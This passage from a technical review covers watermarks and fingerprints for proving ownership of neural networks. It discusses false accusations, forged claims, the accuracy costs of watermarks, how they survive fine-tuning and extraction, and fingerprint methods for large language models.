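Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, ran a search of this kind on over 600 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Without embedding a watermark, they gave each model the same random prompts and counted how often the suspect and its supposed parent chose the same next word or word fragment. The supposed parent had to agree with the suspect significantly more often than each unrelated control model did. There were 10 controls in one collection of models and 57 in the other. Because this takes many comparisons, they set a stricter threshold for the smallest p-values. With ten controls, the smallest has to be below 0.005 instead of 0.05.

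This correction covers the comparisons made for one suspect but not the number of suspects, so an owner with 1,000 suspects would need a further correction. Between 90% and 95% of the test's accusations were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the true descendants. Those figures come from collections in which most models were descendants (383 of 531 in the larger one). Where descendants are rarer, a larger share of the test's accusations would be false.

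### Models that share data or a base

Adding more prompts does not remove the errors that arise when honest models resemble each other. Nikolić and colleagues give the example of two independent models for medical diagnosis, which may answer alike because they do the same specialised job. If the controls are all general-purpose models, this similarity will look suspicious. Nikolić and colleagues could set a limit on the errors from random sampling, but could only measure those from unsuitable controls.

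Dataset inference, a test that looks for signs that a suspect model learned from the owner's training data, can lead to false accusations. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports results for both honest models and copies. On CIFAR-10, the highest-scoring honest model reached 90.0% on the paper's scale, while the lowest-scoring copy reached 72.8%. Any threshold low enough to catch all the copies would have led to at least one false accusation. The honest models had learned from different images of the same kind, which was enough to make them resemble the owner's model.

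Watermarks are less exposed to this problem because an honest model is unlikely to learn an arbitrary secret response. *DeepTracer* (2025) tested a watermark whose triggers combine features of four classes. Unmarked CIFAR-10 models trained on the same or similar data matched no more than 1% of the triggers. The rate rose to 4.5% for models trained with CutMix, a common technique that pastes part of one training image into another, possibly because the combined images resembled the triggers. This was still far below the 20% threshold, but an ordinary training choice can multiply the false-match rate, so the unmarked models used for testing should differ in training method as well as random start.

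False accusations are harder to avoid when models share a base. Many developers now fine-tune the same public model on their own data, so their products have much in common from the start. According to *Holmes* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), tests based on a model's natural features can mistake these similarities for theft. The paper's method tries to subtract the similarities. The owner fine-tunes the base again without the examples that the protected model learned best, and makes a second version in which those examples are deliberately corrupted. A classifier then learns which differences in output are specific to the owner's model.

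Whether a watermark leads to a false accusation depends on who embedded it and when. If the owner fine-tunes a public base model and then adds a watermark, a rival who starts from the same base won't have it in their model. If the maker of the base embedded the watermark, every fine-tuned version may carry it, including those of customers who paid for a licence. A match then shows where a model came from, but not whether its developer broke any rules.

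### Deliberate false claims

A dishonest claimant can choose triggers to fit someone else's model and present them as a watermark. *MeMark* (2026), which proposes a watermark for networks whose units communicate in pulses, tests this. The claimant's first key matched 16 of 32 output bits, the number expected from guessing. After inspecting the model, the claimant chose a key that matched all 32, without changing the model.

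The dated commitments of Adi and colleagues prevent such claims because the claimant's commitment would be dated too late. They also required that someone who knows the watermarking method be unable to prepare a key in advance and use it to claim models they have never seen. They assume that an unmarked model labels meaningless images at random, with each label equally likely.

The number of commitments also has to be limited. If each registered key has a one in twenty chance of matching an unrelated model, someone who registers 14 keys has a better than even chance that at least one will match. A judge should ask how many keys a claimant has registered and demand stronger evidence from someone with many.

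Liu and colleagues found a more serious gap, which exists even when a claimant makes only one commitment. Their dishonest claimant registers the triggers before the other model exists, without knowing anything about its design. The claimant embeds no watermark and simply picks altered images that many independently trained models misclassify in the same way. The commitment proves when the claimant chose the triggers, but not that they were fair.

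They considered several ways for a judge to set the threshold. The strictest uses the lowest match rate among known copies, and a compromise averages the rates of copies and honest models. The table shows their results for the scheme of Adi and colleagues, with 100 triggers.

| Honest model | Compromise threshold | Strictest threshold | Triggers matched in a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 29.0% | 48.0% | 94% to 99% |
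| Ten classes from ImageNet | 23.5% | 32.0% | 73% to 94% |
| Amazon's commercial face-recognition service | 42.4% | 59.0% | 68% |

At the compromise threshold, false claims succeeded against all six schemes tested. The binomial formula does not predict this, because it gives an honest ten-class model that answers at random a chance of less than $10^{-85}$ of matching 94 of 100 triggers. The honest models most like the claimant's were often the easiest to claim falsely. With the entangled watermark on CIFAR-10, the match rate was 69% when the two models had different architectures and different training images, and 100% when they had the same architecture.

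Liu and colleagues tested false claims on only ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so it is unclear how well such claims would work on the full dataset. Even with ten classes, independent models disagreed more about the wrong label than they did on CIFAR-10. With 1,000, there are many more wrong labels to choose from, so a claimant might find it harder to make the models agree on one.

### Replies to false claims

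Later work has mostly addressed fingerprints, which identify a model by its natural responses. *SELF* (2025) found that carefully chosen inputs raised an existing method's similarity score for two unrelated language models, Llama2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, from 28% to 95%. It proposes a fingerprint based on mathematical properties of the weights, which rated unrelated models as dissimilar in its tests.

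In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in methods that compare the outputs of two models. In one test on dog breeds, a false claim reduced the measured distance between independent models from 0.131 to 0.093, below the average of 0.108 for real copies. To prevent this, they fix a target signature in advance and require the suspect's outputs to reproduce it. This blocked all the false claims they tried and raised no false alarms on independent models. A fixed target may not be enough for watermarks, however, because Liu and colleagues made false claims against the entangled watermark, which also prescribes the label for every trigger.

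A stronger version would make the labels depend on the exact triggers. In the scheme of Kallas and Furon, described earlier, changing any trigger changes every label, so a claimant who altered the images to fit the labels would get new labels and have to start again. This should make such claims much harder, but Liu and colleagues did not test that scheme. They did test DAWN, which also computes labels with a secret key but deliberately gives slightly altered images the same label, so the claimant could alter them freely.

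Honest developers can also protect their models by training them to resist adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the match rate in a false claim from 94.3% to 32.5%, which is still above the compromise threshold of 29% for abstract images. It also lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1% and made training take 3 to 30 times as long. At that rate, a 100-hour ImageNet run would take 300 to 3,000 hours.

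Liu and colleagues also suggest giving the judge a larger role. The judge could choose the triggers, but every owner would then have to contact the judge before releasing a model, even if no dispute arose. Alternatively, the judge could run the claimant's triggers on several independently trained models and reject the claim if any of those models also appear to be copies. This takes far fewer models than measuring a low false-alarm rate. If the triggers would make at least half of all honest models look like copies, testing five models gives the judge a 97% chance of finding at least one that does. The judge would have to keep these models secret and limit the number of claims, since a claimant who could query them might choose triggers that flag the accused model but not the judge's models. In a dispute over a model trained on private data, the judge would first have to obtain similar data.

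## Do accuracy and the watermark itself survive on large datasets?

Adi and colleagues found no clear loss of accuracy on ImageNet when they included 100 triggers from the start of training. After 30 passes through the training data, an unmarked 18-layer network classified 66.64% of the test images correctly and a marked one 66.51%. The gap of 0.13 points, or 65 of the 50,000 test images, is smaller than the sampling error of about 0.2 points. When an answer counted as correct if the right class was among the model's five most likely, the marked model scored slightly higher, at 87.21% against 87.11%. The marked model gave the chosen label for all 100 triggers, and the unmarked model did so for none.

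Both networks were slightly less accurate than published ResNet-18 models because Adi and colleagues cut training short. A fully trained or larger network might lose more accuracy from watermarking.

### What one percentage point is worth

Lukas and colleagues, however, tested eleven schemes and found that embedding a watermark lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. DeepMarks, which writes into the weights, lowered it the least on both. DeepSigns, the scheme of Darvish Rouhani and colleagues that had been so hard to tune on ImageNet, lowered accuracy there by more than three points. Lukas and colleagues added their watermarks to finished models and used a larger network than Adi and colleagues, and either difference could explain why they found a loss.

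Losing one point of accuracy increases mistakes by a larger percentage on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. The models in this comparison were about 94.2% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 75.5% on ImageNet. One point is 100 extra mistakes on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, an increase of 17%. On ImageNet it is 500 extra mistakes on 50,000 images, but the model was already making more than 12,000, so the increase is only 4%. An ImageNet network can also gain or lose a point for trivial reasons. In the resolution experiment described earlier, a network gained 1.4 points just from being tested on larger images.

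However, average accuracy can hide a serious fault. Lukas and colleagues found that a model sometimes unlearned a whole class when they embedded the entangled watermark or stamped patterns. Losing a class would lower average accuracy by up to ten points on CIFAR-10, an obvious drop, but by only about 0.1 points on ImageNet. A one-point loss on ImageNet could therefore, in principle, mean that the model has unlearned ten classes. The researchers recommend checking accuracy class by class, which matters most to an owner whose customers depend on a few classes.

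### Accuracy on harder tasks

*DeepTracer*, whose triggers combine pictures from four classes, reports newer results for ImageNet. Its watermark lowered accuracy by 1.78 points on a ResNet-50, 1.14 on a DenseNet-161 and 0.45 on an EfficientNet-B2, with a success rate of 100% on all three. These losses are close to the one point that Lukas and colleagues found four years earlier.

The same paper compares ten schemes on smaller datasets. The median loss of accuracy was 0.3 points on Fashion MNIST, 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on CIFAR-100. The larger loss on CIFAR-100 is consistent with Jia and colleagues' suspicion that watermarks do more harm when there are more classes, but the unmarked CIFAR-100 models were only about 52% accurate, compared with 74% for the same type of network in Adi and colleagues' experiments. Adi and colleagues' abstract images reduced accuracy by 3.2 points in the newer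 test and 0.3 in the original one. The entangled watermark raised accuracy by 7.4 points, which suggests that the unmarked models were poorly trained and that small changes in training could change the results a lot. If the number of classes alone caused the loss, the loss should also have been larger on ImageNet, which has ten times as many classes.

The kind of data can matter as much as the number of classes. When Yang and colleagues extended their compressed-image watermark to other media, accuracy fell most on UCF101, a collection of short videos showing 101 kinds of action, where it dropped by 4.78%.

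### After training on a new task

Many people who obtain a model adapt it to their own task, which can damage the watermark even unintentionally. Adi and colleagues tested this by training marked models further on a different dataset. The new task usually has different classes, so they saved the original output layer and put it back to test the triggers. An owner running this test would need the suspect model's file, because a service that sells only the new model's answers would not offer the old classes.

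The last column gives the probability that an unmarked model would match at least as many of the 100 triggers, calculated with the binomial formula given earlier.

| Original task | New task | Accuracy on the new task | Triggers still matched | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 81.87% | 72 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁹ |
| CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | 77.3% | 62 | 4 × 10⁻⁹⁷ |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 90.53% | 24 | 7 × 10⁻⁵⁰ |
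| ImageNet | ImageNet | 66.62% | 100 | 10⁻³⁰⁰ |

These rows are not directly comparable, so the fall from 72 to 24 does not establish that watermarks are more fragile in models trained on large datasets. The original task, the new task and the number of classes all change between them. STL-10 has 5,000 labelled training images and CIFAR-10 has 50,000, so one pass through CIFAR-10 adjusts the weights about ten times as often. The ImageNet model may therefore have moved further from its starting point. It could also assign a trigger to any of 999 wrong classes, instead of nine. For 52 of the triggers, the chosen label was still among the model's five most likely answers, so for many of them the response had weakened but not disappeared.

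The 24 matches are about as strong evidence of ownership as the 72, because chance matches are much rarer with 1,000 classes. But a few more passes might have removed the watermark, so an owner would still want to know how fast it fades. To find out whether the size of the original dataset matters, researchers would have to train the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models further on one common dataset for the same number of batches.

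Every trigger survived fine-tuning when the new data came from ImageNet itself. This is a mild test, because fine-tuning on familiar images may change the weights very little.

### Deliberate removal

Lukas and colleagues tested the eleven schemes against many removal methods. They counted a watermark as removed if its success rate fell below the decision threshold and the model lost no more than five points of accuracy. By this standard, none of the schemes was robust on either dataset.

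Removing watermarks reduced accuracy more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Every CIFAR-10 watermark could be removed with a loss of less than one point, while on ImageNet the loss was three points for the entangled watermark and up to two for the others. One method removed all eleven watermarks on CIFAR-10, but ImageNet required a combination of two. Methods that modify the model's file removed every watermark on both datasets, except the entangled one on ImageNet.

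Good results on CIFAR-10 did not guarantee good results on ImageNet, or vice versa. DAWN, which deliberately gives a few wrong answers, survived ordinary extraction on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. The borderline images of Le Merrer and colleagues survived it on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. Testing only on CIFAR-10 would therefore have ranked these two schemes in the wrong order for an ImageNet model.

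The largest difference was in the amount of data needed to make an accurate copy without the watermark, which was about 5,000 images on CIFAR-10 and at least 500,000 on ImageNet.

### Does the need for data protect the owner?

The watermark probably survives if suitable images are rare. Lukas and colleagues also tried copying the models with pictures from a different collection. On CIFAR-10 almost all the watermarks survived, and on ImageNet the copies were not accurate enough to be useful. A hospital that trained a model on its own scans would be fairly safe from an outsider who could find only unrelated photographs. Half a million scans of the right kind would be hard to collect, and anyone who had them might prefer to train a new model.

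For ordinary photographs, the requirement is a weaker barrier. The web has far more than 500,000 photographs, and they don't need labels because the owner's model provides them. Computation is hardly an obstacle either. According to Lukas and colleagues, one successful type of copying on ImageNet takes 23 hours on a single processor and costs about $10.

The requirement may also depend on the number of classes rather than the size of the dataset, since 5,000 images for ten classes and 500,000 for 1,000 classes both come to 500 per class. If so, a model trained on a million images in ten classes would be no better protected than a CIFAR-10 model. Two datasets are too few to tell, because ImageNet has both more images and more classes than CIFAR-10.

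The extra loss of accuracy on ImageNet is also less of a deterrent than it seems. Losing two points of accuracy on ImageNet increases the number of mistakes by about 8%, while losing one point on CIFAR-10 increases it by 17%, so by this measure a thief may give up no more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The five-point limit on accuracy loss is also stricter for ImageNet by this measure, because it allows 20% more mistakes there and 86% more on CIFAR-10. A thief willing to accept a larger loss could therefore have used methods on ImageNet that the limit excluded.

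The 500,000-image figure dates from 2021. Lukas and colleagues noted that people could already download models trained on other images, and that models trained on up to 300 million images needed much less data to learn a new task. A thief who starts from a better public model may now need fewer.

### Making the watermark harder to dislodge

One response is to prepare the watermark during training for later damage. In *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2023) found many models that differed only slightly in their weights from a marked model and classified ordinary images well, but no longer responded to the triggers. In one case, changing the weights by 3% relative to their overall size was enough to stop a model responding to them. Further training can easily produce one of these models.

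Their method looks for such a neighbour at every training step and teaches the network to respond to the triggers there as well:

$\min_{\theta} \left[ L(\theta, D) + \alpha \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon \lVert \theta \rVert} L(\theta + \delta, W) \right]$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $D$ the ordinary images, $W$ the triggers, and $L$ the loss on each set. The inner part finds the small change $\delta$, limited to a fraction $\epsilon$ of the size of the weights, that harms the watermark most. The outer part adjusts the weights so the watermark survives this change. The factor $\alpha$, set to 0.01 on the CIFAR sets, balances the watermark against the original task.

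The method failed at first, leaving the watermark on CIFAR-10 weaker than ordinary training did. Gan and colleagues traced this to batch normalisation, the rescaling step described earlier. They had rescaled the triggers as a separate batch, although anyone who trains the model further would use ordinary images. When they rescaled the triggers with the statistics of ordinary images instead, the watermark's average success rate after removal attempts rose from 17% to 90%.

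They tested the method with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes and 50,000 training images. The subset is less than 4% of the ImageNet competition set and has as many training images and classes as CIFAR-100, so it tests larger photographs but not a larger dataset. Each figure below is an average over three runs, and the success rates are also averaged over six kinds of removal attempt.

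| Triggers | Training | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: success rate left | ImageNet subset: accuracy | ImageNet subset: success rate left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images stamped "TEST" | ordinary | 93.9% | 40% | 74.8% | 20% |
| Images stamped "TEST" | protected | 93.4% | 90% | 72.3% | 60% |
| Images with noise | ordinary | 93.6% | 14% | 74.5% | 10% |
| Images with noise | protected | 93.5% | 54% | 71.5% | 34% |
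| House numbers | ordinary | 93.5% | 24% | 74.7% | 49% |
| House numbers | protected | 93.3% | 94% | 73.6% | 93% |

The protection lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, but by between 1.1 and 3.0 points on the ImageNet subset. It also worked less well on the subset for two of the three kinds of trigger. This may be partly because Gan and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 2% on CIFAR-10 and only 1% on the subset, so the network was trained against smaller changes. A higher value might have protected the watermark better but reduced accuracy further.

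Watermarks made from house-number images, which are unrelated to the original task, survived almost equally well on both datasets. With ordinary training, they survived better on the ImageNet subset than on CIFAR-10. The "TEST" images survived less well on the ImageNet subset, so results from one type of watermark image don't show whether larger photographs weaken watermarks in general.

### Larger and newer networks

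*Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* tested five embedding methods, including those of Adi et al., Jia et al. and Gan et al., on a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. Both trained on about 35,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 200 triggers. Without a watermark, the ResNet was 87.86% accurate and the transformer 77.06%.

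Most of the methods had little effect on the ResNet's accuracy, but the entangled watermark lowered it by more than five points. The transformer became 1.3 to 3.1 points more accurate with the triggers of Adi and colleagues. A watermark is unlikely to make a model better at its task, so differences between training runs probably explain the gain. If such differences can reach three points, comparing one watermarked model with one unwatermarked model can't reliably show a one-point loss.

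All five watermarks weakened when the models were trained further, and none was consistently stronger than the rest. On the ResNet, retraining the model on its original training data restored its response to some triggers, even though this data contained no triggers. With small changes to the weights, the success rate sometimes recovered to 100%. Fine-tuning had evidently suppressed the watermark without erasing it. An owner could use this recovery method only if the holder of the suspect model allowed retraining, and it did not work on extracted models.

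How much of the watermark survived extraction depended heavily on the type of network. With house numbers as triggers, an extracted ResNet matched 40.5% of them under the method of Gan and colleagues, and an extracted transformer matched 96.5%. Under the method of Adi and colleagues, the figures were 18% and 27.5%. The 18% may be little evidence of a watermark, because all the triggers had the same label. In the *DeepTracer* comparison, an unmarked CIFAR-10 model matched 18.6% of triggers taken from an unrelated dataset. Both networks were tested on the same small images. Much of the fall that Jia and colleagues saw on Fashion MNIST also came from changing networks without changing the images, but here the newer type of network kept more of the watermark.

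In *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, Yao, Song and Jin tested the widest range of networks, with eleven for images and two for text. Like Uchida and colleagues, they embed a watermark of 256 bits in the weights, but their bits also determine which weights hold the watermark. The owner computes the bits from a secret key with a hash function, repeats them along a layer's weights, and keeps only the weights that line up with a 1. Each round keeps about half of the remaining weights, so the usual four rounds leave about a sixteenth. Someone with a different key would select mostly different weights, so a second watermark is less likely to overwrite the first. The method suits large layers because many weights remain after the selection.

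The experiments used five image datasets. The largest was TinyImageNet, with 100,000 training images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes. The others were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and two collections of photographed objects, Caltech-101 and Caltech-256, with roughly 9,000 and 30,000 images. On TinyImageNet, the watermark lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 53.48% to 53.22%. The accuracy of nine other networks, trained on CIFAR-100, changed by between −1.3 and +0.7 points, with an average loss of 0.2. The key recovered every watermark bit in all of them.

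These networks include three transformers, but a large network is not necessarily a realistic test. The ViT-B/16 was only 39% accurate on CIFAR-100, about half as accurate as the ResNet-34, so it had learned the task badly before watermarking.

Yao and colleagues also trained the marked models on new tasks, updating only the output layer and the layers that held the watermark. Their own watermark kept all its bits in every case. The older watermark by Uchida and colleagues kept 86% of its bits when a ResNet-18 moved from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, and 70% in the other direction. Between the Caltech datasets, it also lost more bits when the new task had more classes. Yao and colleagues require 88.29% of the bits to match, which makes a successful forgery less likely than one in $2^{128}$. The older watermark would fail that test in both CIFAR transfers. Yet if each bit of an unmarked model matches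 half the time, the chance of matching 70% of 256 bits is less than one in a billion, so a 70% match would still be strong evidence if the owner had registered the key in advance.

However, updating so few layers produced poor models. The ResNet-18 that moved from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 was only 49.8% accurate. In a longer version of the paper, *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025), training the whole network raised accuracy to 71.7%, and every bit of the watermark still survived. This result is more convincing because someone would want to use the more accurate model.

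### Extracted models of ImageNet networks

A copy's usability matters even more for extraction. On ImageNet, *DeepTracer* reports a watermark success rate above 99% in extracted models, far higher than the rates of about 20% that Jia and colleagues found on the CIFAR sets. But these copies were only about 19% accurate, so they pose little threat to the owner. A copy good enough to compete with the original might carry a weaker watermark.

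A further test produced better copies by taking only some of the 1,000 classes and leaving out the four that supplied the trigger images. The ten-class copy was 74.2% accurate and matched 27.6% of the triggers, just above the paper's threshold of 20%. With 500 classes, accuracy fell to 43.5% but the copy matched 89.7% of the triggers. The watermark was weakest in the small, specialised copy, which might well be the most useful one to a thief.

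Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T2S*, try to make a watermark survive extraction by rehearsing the theft. The owner trains a simulated copy on the marked model's answers and measures the copy's loss on the triggers, $L_{WM}$. Because the copy's weights $\theta_S$ depend on the original's weights $\theta_T$, the owner can work out how to change the original so that the copy learns the watermark better:

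$\dfrac{\partial L_{WM}}{\partial \theta_T} = \dfrac{\partial L_{WM}}{\partial \theta_S} \cdot \dfrac{\partial \theta_S}{\partial \theta_T}$

Each step requires a lot of computation because the second factor tracks how a change in one network alters the training of another. Rehearsing from the start also failed on CIFAR-10, where the model was stuck at 36.5% accuracy and a 23% success rate after 30 passes. Mei and colleagues therefore train normally first and rehearse only for the last one or two passes.

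By default, the method starts from two trained models, one with a watermark and one without. On ImageNet, training the second model would take another 100 hours at the speed Lukas and colleagues measured. The owner can avoid this by starting both networks from the same unmarked model, although this gave a slightly lower success rate. Mei and colleagues suggest that rehearsing on a small part of the data could make the method practical for large datasets. That would shorten the rehearsal, but the simulated copy would learn from fewer images than a real thief might use.

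## What changes with foundation models?

A foundation model is a large network that a developer trains once on a vast dataset and that many people then adapt to their own tasks. Examples include language models such as Llama and general-purpose image models such as CLIP. Owners usually add a watermark with a short round of further training, because repeating the original training would cost far too much.

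The size of the original dataset then has little effect on the compute needed to embed a watermark. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). In the largest experiment described below, researchers added 24,576 secret prompt-response pairs, each 17 tokens long, to the 8-billion-parameter version. They allowed at most 40 passes through the pairs, which is about 17 million tokens, or roughly a millionth of the number used in the original training.

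Model size matters more, because the computation for each token grows with the number of parameters. Fidelity is also harder to check, because a language model has to keep its ability at arithmetic, programming, French and much else, whereas an image classifier has one main accuracy figure. Users routinely fine-tune these models, so a watermark has to survive fine-tuning even when nobody is trying to remove it. The watermark also has to be added late, and Adi and colleagues found that late additions were sometimes less durable in small classifiers.

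### Secret prompts in language models

Language model researchers call a secret prompt and its trained response a fingerprint, which works like one trigger and its label. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, by Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, is about how many fingerprints a model can hold.

As with triggers, an owner needs many fingerprints, because proving ownership publicly uses them up and every customer's copy may need its own set. In earlier designs, prompts made of random words did little harm to the model, but anyone running a copy could recognise and block them. Fingerprints that paired ordinary English sentences with randomly chosen responses were harder to spot, but the model's general ability dropped significantly beyond 256 of them.

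Nasery and colleagues suspected that the random responses caused the damage. After an ordinary sentence, a model gives a random word almost no probability, so training has to change the weights a lot to make that word the first choice. Their method, Perinucleus sampling, picks a response that is plausible but uncommon:

1. A language model writes the start of a sentence, beginning with a common English word. This is the secret prompt.
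2. The owner's model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the owner sorts the tokens from most to least likely.
3. Going down the list, the owner adds up the probabilities until they reach a threshold $t$, set at 0.8. The tokens passed so far are called the nucleus.
4. The owner picks one of the next $k$ tokens at random, with $k$ set at 3, and makes it the response.

Suppose the four most likely tokens have probabilities of 50%, 25%, 10% and 4%. The first three add up to 85%, so they form the nucleus, and the response is the fourth, fifth or sixth most likely token. In one real example, the prompt ends with proteins playing "a vital role" and the response begins with "as". On average, the original model gave the chosen response a probability of 1.4%.

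The owner then trains the model on the fingerprints, with two safeguards for its other abilities. After every training step, the new weights are a mixture of the updated weights $\tilde{\theta}$ and the original ones $\theta_0$:

$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\lambda)\,\tilde{\theta} + \lambda\,\theta_0$

With $\lambda$ at 0.75, each step moves the model's weights three quarters of the way back to their original values. The owner also uses text generated by the original model for a quarter of the training data, so that training reinforces the model's usual behaviour.

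With this method, Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 fingerprints into Llama-3.1-8B without a significant drop in its average score on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. That is 96 times the number at which the earlier English design began to fail. Scores fell a little more, by about 5% of the original score, for Gemma-9B, Mistral-7B and a version of Llama trained to follow instructions.

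### How many fingerprints last

To test durability, they trained the marked model for two passes on Alpaca, a set of about 50,000 pairs of instructions and answers. The table shows the results for 1,024 fingerprints.

| Response | Safeguards during embedding | Average test score | Fingerprints left after Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | no | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random | yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Perinucleus | no | 58.0 | 97.1% |
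| Perinucleus | yes | 61.1 | 77% |

Choosing better responses improved both figures. The safeguards raised the test score by three points but made the fingerprints easier to forget, so an owner has to weigh general ability against durability. Without the safeguards, simulating later fine-tuning during embedding raised the figure in the last column to 99.3%. This technique resembles the rehearsal that Mei and colleagues used for image classifiers.

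As more fingerprints are embedded, a smaller share survives fine-tuning, but the total number that survives still rises. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, more than 60% of 8,192 fingerprints remained, or about 4,900, compared with about 790 of 1,024. Fine-tuning on a set of mathematics problems erased fewer fingerprints than Alpaca did, perhaps because its prompts looked less like the secret fingerprint prompts.

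Companies that run a language model often put a system prompt before every question, which can hide fingerprints without changing the weights. In a model with 1,024 fingerprints, system prompts cut the share of correct fingerprint responses from 99.2% to 55.1%. The share stayed at 98.5% when the owner included such prompts while embedding the fingerprints.

Large sets also help an owner trace a leak when several customers pool their copies, since fingerprints that only one copy contains can then be avoided. Nasery and colleagues give each fingerprint to a random selection of copies, so that any small group still has some in common. In tests with 2,048 copies and three customers working together, the owner almost always identified one of them if there were more than 2,048 fingerprints in total, or about 500 in each copy. For $N$ copies, a group of at most $K$ customers and a failure probability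 of $\delta$, they proved that a number of this order is enough:

$M = O\!\left(2^K K^{K+1} \log(N/\delta)\right)$

A third colluding customer multiplies this by about 20. If the owner accepts a 1% chance of failure, increasing the number of copies from a thousand to a million adds only 60%.

### The false-alarm bound

If an owner tests $M$ fingerprints and claims the model when at least $m$ of them match, the chance of falsely claiming an unmarked model is at most

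$\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{2}{M}\left(m-\dfrac{M}{k}\right)^2\right)$

This is Hoeffding's inequality again, with $k$ candidate responses in place of the classes of an image classifier. With $k = 3$ and all 20 fingerprints intact, the bound is $\exp(-2 \cdot 20 \cdot (2/3)^2)$, or about $2 \times 10^{-8}$. If only half survive, it rises to $\exp(-20/18)$, or 0.33, which is useless as evidence. The owner then needs about 250 fingerprints to bring the bound below one in a million. The exact binomial probability is lower, at 9% for ten matches out of 20, but reaching one in a million still takes about 200 fingerprints.

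| Fingerprints that survive | Number needed with $k = 3$ | Number needed with $k = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16 | 9 |
| 60% | 98 | 28 |
| Half | 249 | 44 |
| One third | no number is enough | 127 |

At 98 fingerprints per proof, a set of 8,192 would last for about 80 public disputes. Choosing from more responses would make the set last longer, and the test scores stayed about the same for $k$ up to 10. However, the added responses are less likely to begin with, so the model might forget them sooner.

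As with randomly labelled triggers, the bound holds whatever the unmarked model answers, even if it started from the same public base. This assumes that the owner made a separate random choice for each prompt, without looking at the suspect model, and kept the choices secret. The owner must also have fixed the number of matches required in advance and kept the prompts that failed in the count. Finally, the suspect's developer must never have trained on the fingerprints. Nasery and colleagues suggest computing the choices from a hash of the prompts and a secret key, so that the owner can show a judge that they weren't picked to fit the suspect model.

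With $k = 3$, the bound allows an unmarked model a one in three chance of matching each fingerprint, which is very cautious. The original model never matches when it gives its most likely answer, because that answer is always inside the nucleus. On 14 public unmarked models, the secret responses mostly had probabilities far below 10%, and as few as ten fingerprints separated marked from unmarked models well. An owner could use such measurements to justify a lower threshold, but that threshold would be reliable only if the owner had tested enough unmarked models.

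### A signal spread over many answers

In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) argue that memorised responses are too fragile, however many there are. They replace the list of prompts with a whole domain, such as French text, and the fixed responses with a slight statistical bias in the model's wording.

The bias comes from a technique for marking generated text, used here to recognise the model. For each new token, a secret key and the preceding token determine which quarter of the vocabulary is "green"; the rest is "red". The owner trains the model to favour green tokens in French. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model with the bias added. On other text, a second term in the loss penalises the model for giving any token a higher probability than the original did. Embedding took 2,500 steps with batches of 64 for models of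 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

To check a suspect, the owner asks 1,000 questions in French, joins the answers and counts the green tokens. If the share is $g$ among $n$ tokens, the test statistic is, apart from a small correction,

$z = \dfrac{g - 0.25}{\sqrt{0.25 \cdot 0.75 / n}}$

A $z$ above 3.09 should occur by chance in about one in 1,000 unmarked models. Reaching it takes a green share of 31% with 500 tokens, but only 25.6% with 50,000, so the watermark can remain detectable across many answers even after fine-tuning has nearly erased it from any single one. With 50,000 tokens, a stricter limit of one in a million would raise the required share only to 25.9%.

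The owner detected the watermark in every repetition of every test, including fine-tuning on three datasets, compression and further training on French conversations. The queries would cost about $0.20 at a commercial model's prices. To check for false alarms, Gloaguen and colleagues ran the test on the three original models and found no watermark. Three models are too few to establish a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, so that figure depends on the formula.

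Average scores on eight benchmarks fell by one point at most. For the 8-billion-parameter model, however, a language model acting as judge rated the answers in French 4.8 out of 10 instead of 6.9. The score on a French benchmark fell by only a point, so the answers were probably still mostly correct but less well written. As with the ImageNet models that unlearned a class, an average over many tasks can hide damage to one of them. An owner with French customers would have to choose another subject, or accept a weaker bias and ask more questions.

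Gloaguen and colleagues also tested an adapted version of the Perinucleus method, with 1,024 fingerprints. After fine-tuning, it failed in 17 of 18 combinations of model, dataset and training method. In the original study, 77% of the fingerprints survived fine-tuning, but the test conditions were different. The adapted version used longer responses and models already trained to follow instructions, and it counted only exact matches. The later fine-tuning on Alpaca was also heavier, with three passes instead of two and twice the learning rate.

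The threshold may also have contributed to the "not detected" verdicts. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the bound with $k = 3$ requires 401 matches out of 1,024. An unmarked model would hardly ever reproduce a long response exactly, so far fewer matches could have been convincing. The adapted fingerprints were clearly less durable than the originals, but failing to detect them doesn't mean they were gone.

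### Image models that give no labels

Vision foundation models turn a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that developers use as the starting point for other tasks. An embedding has no class label to attach to a trigger, so in RandMark, Chistyakova and Pautov hide a message in the embedding itself. They take 1,000 random ImageNet photographs and assign each a random string of 32 bits. A small network mixes the string into the picture, the foundation model produces an embedding, and a second small network recovers the bits from it. All three networks train together, with a loss that also keeps the embeddings close to the original ones.

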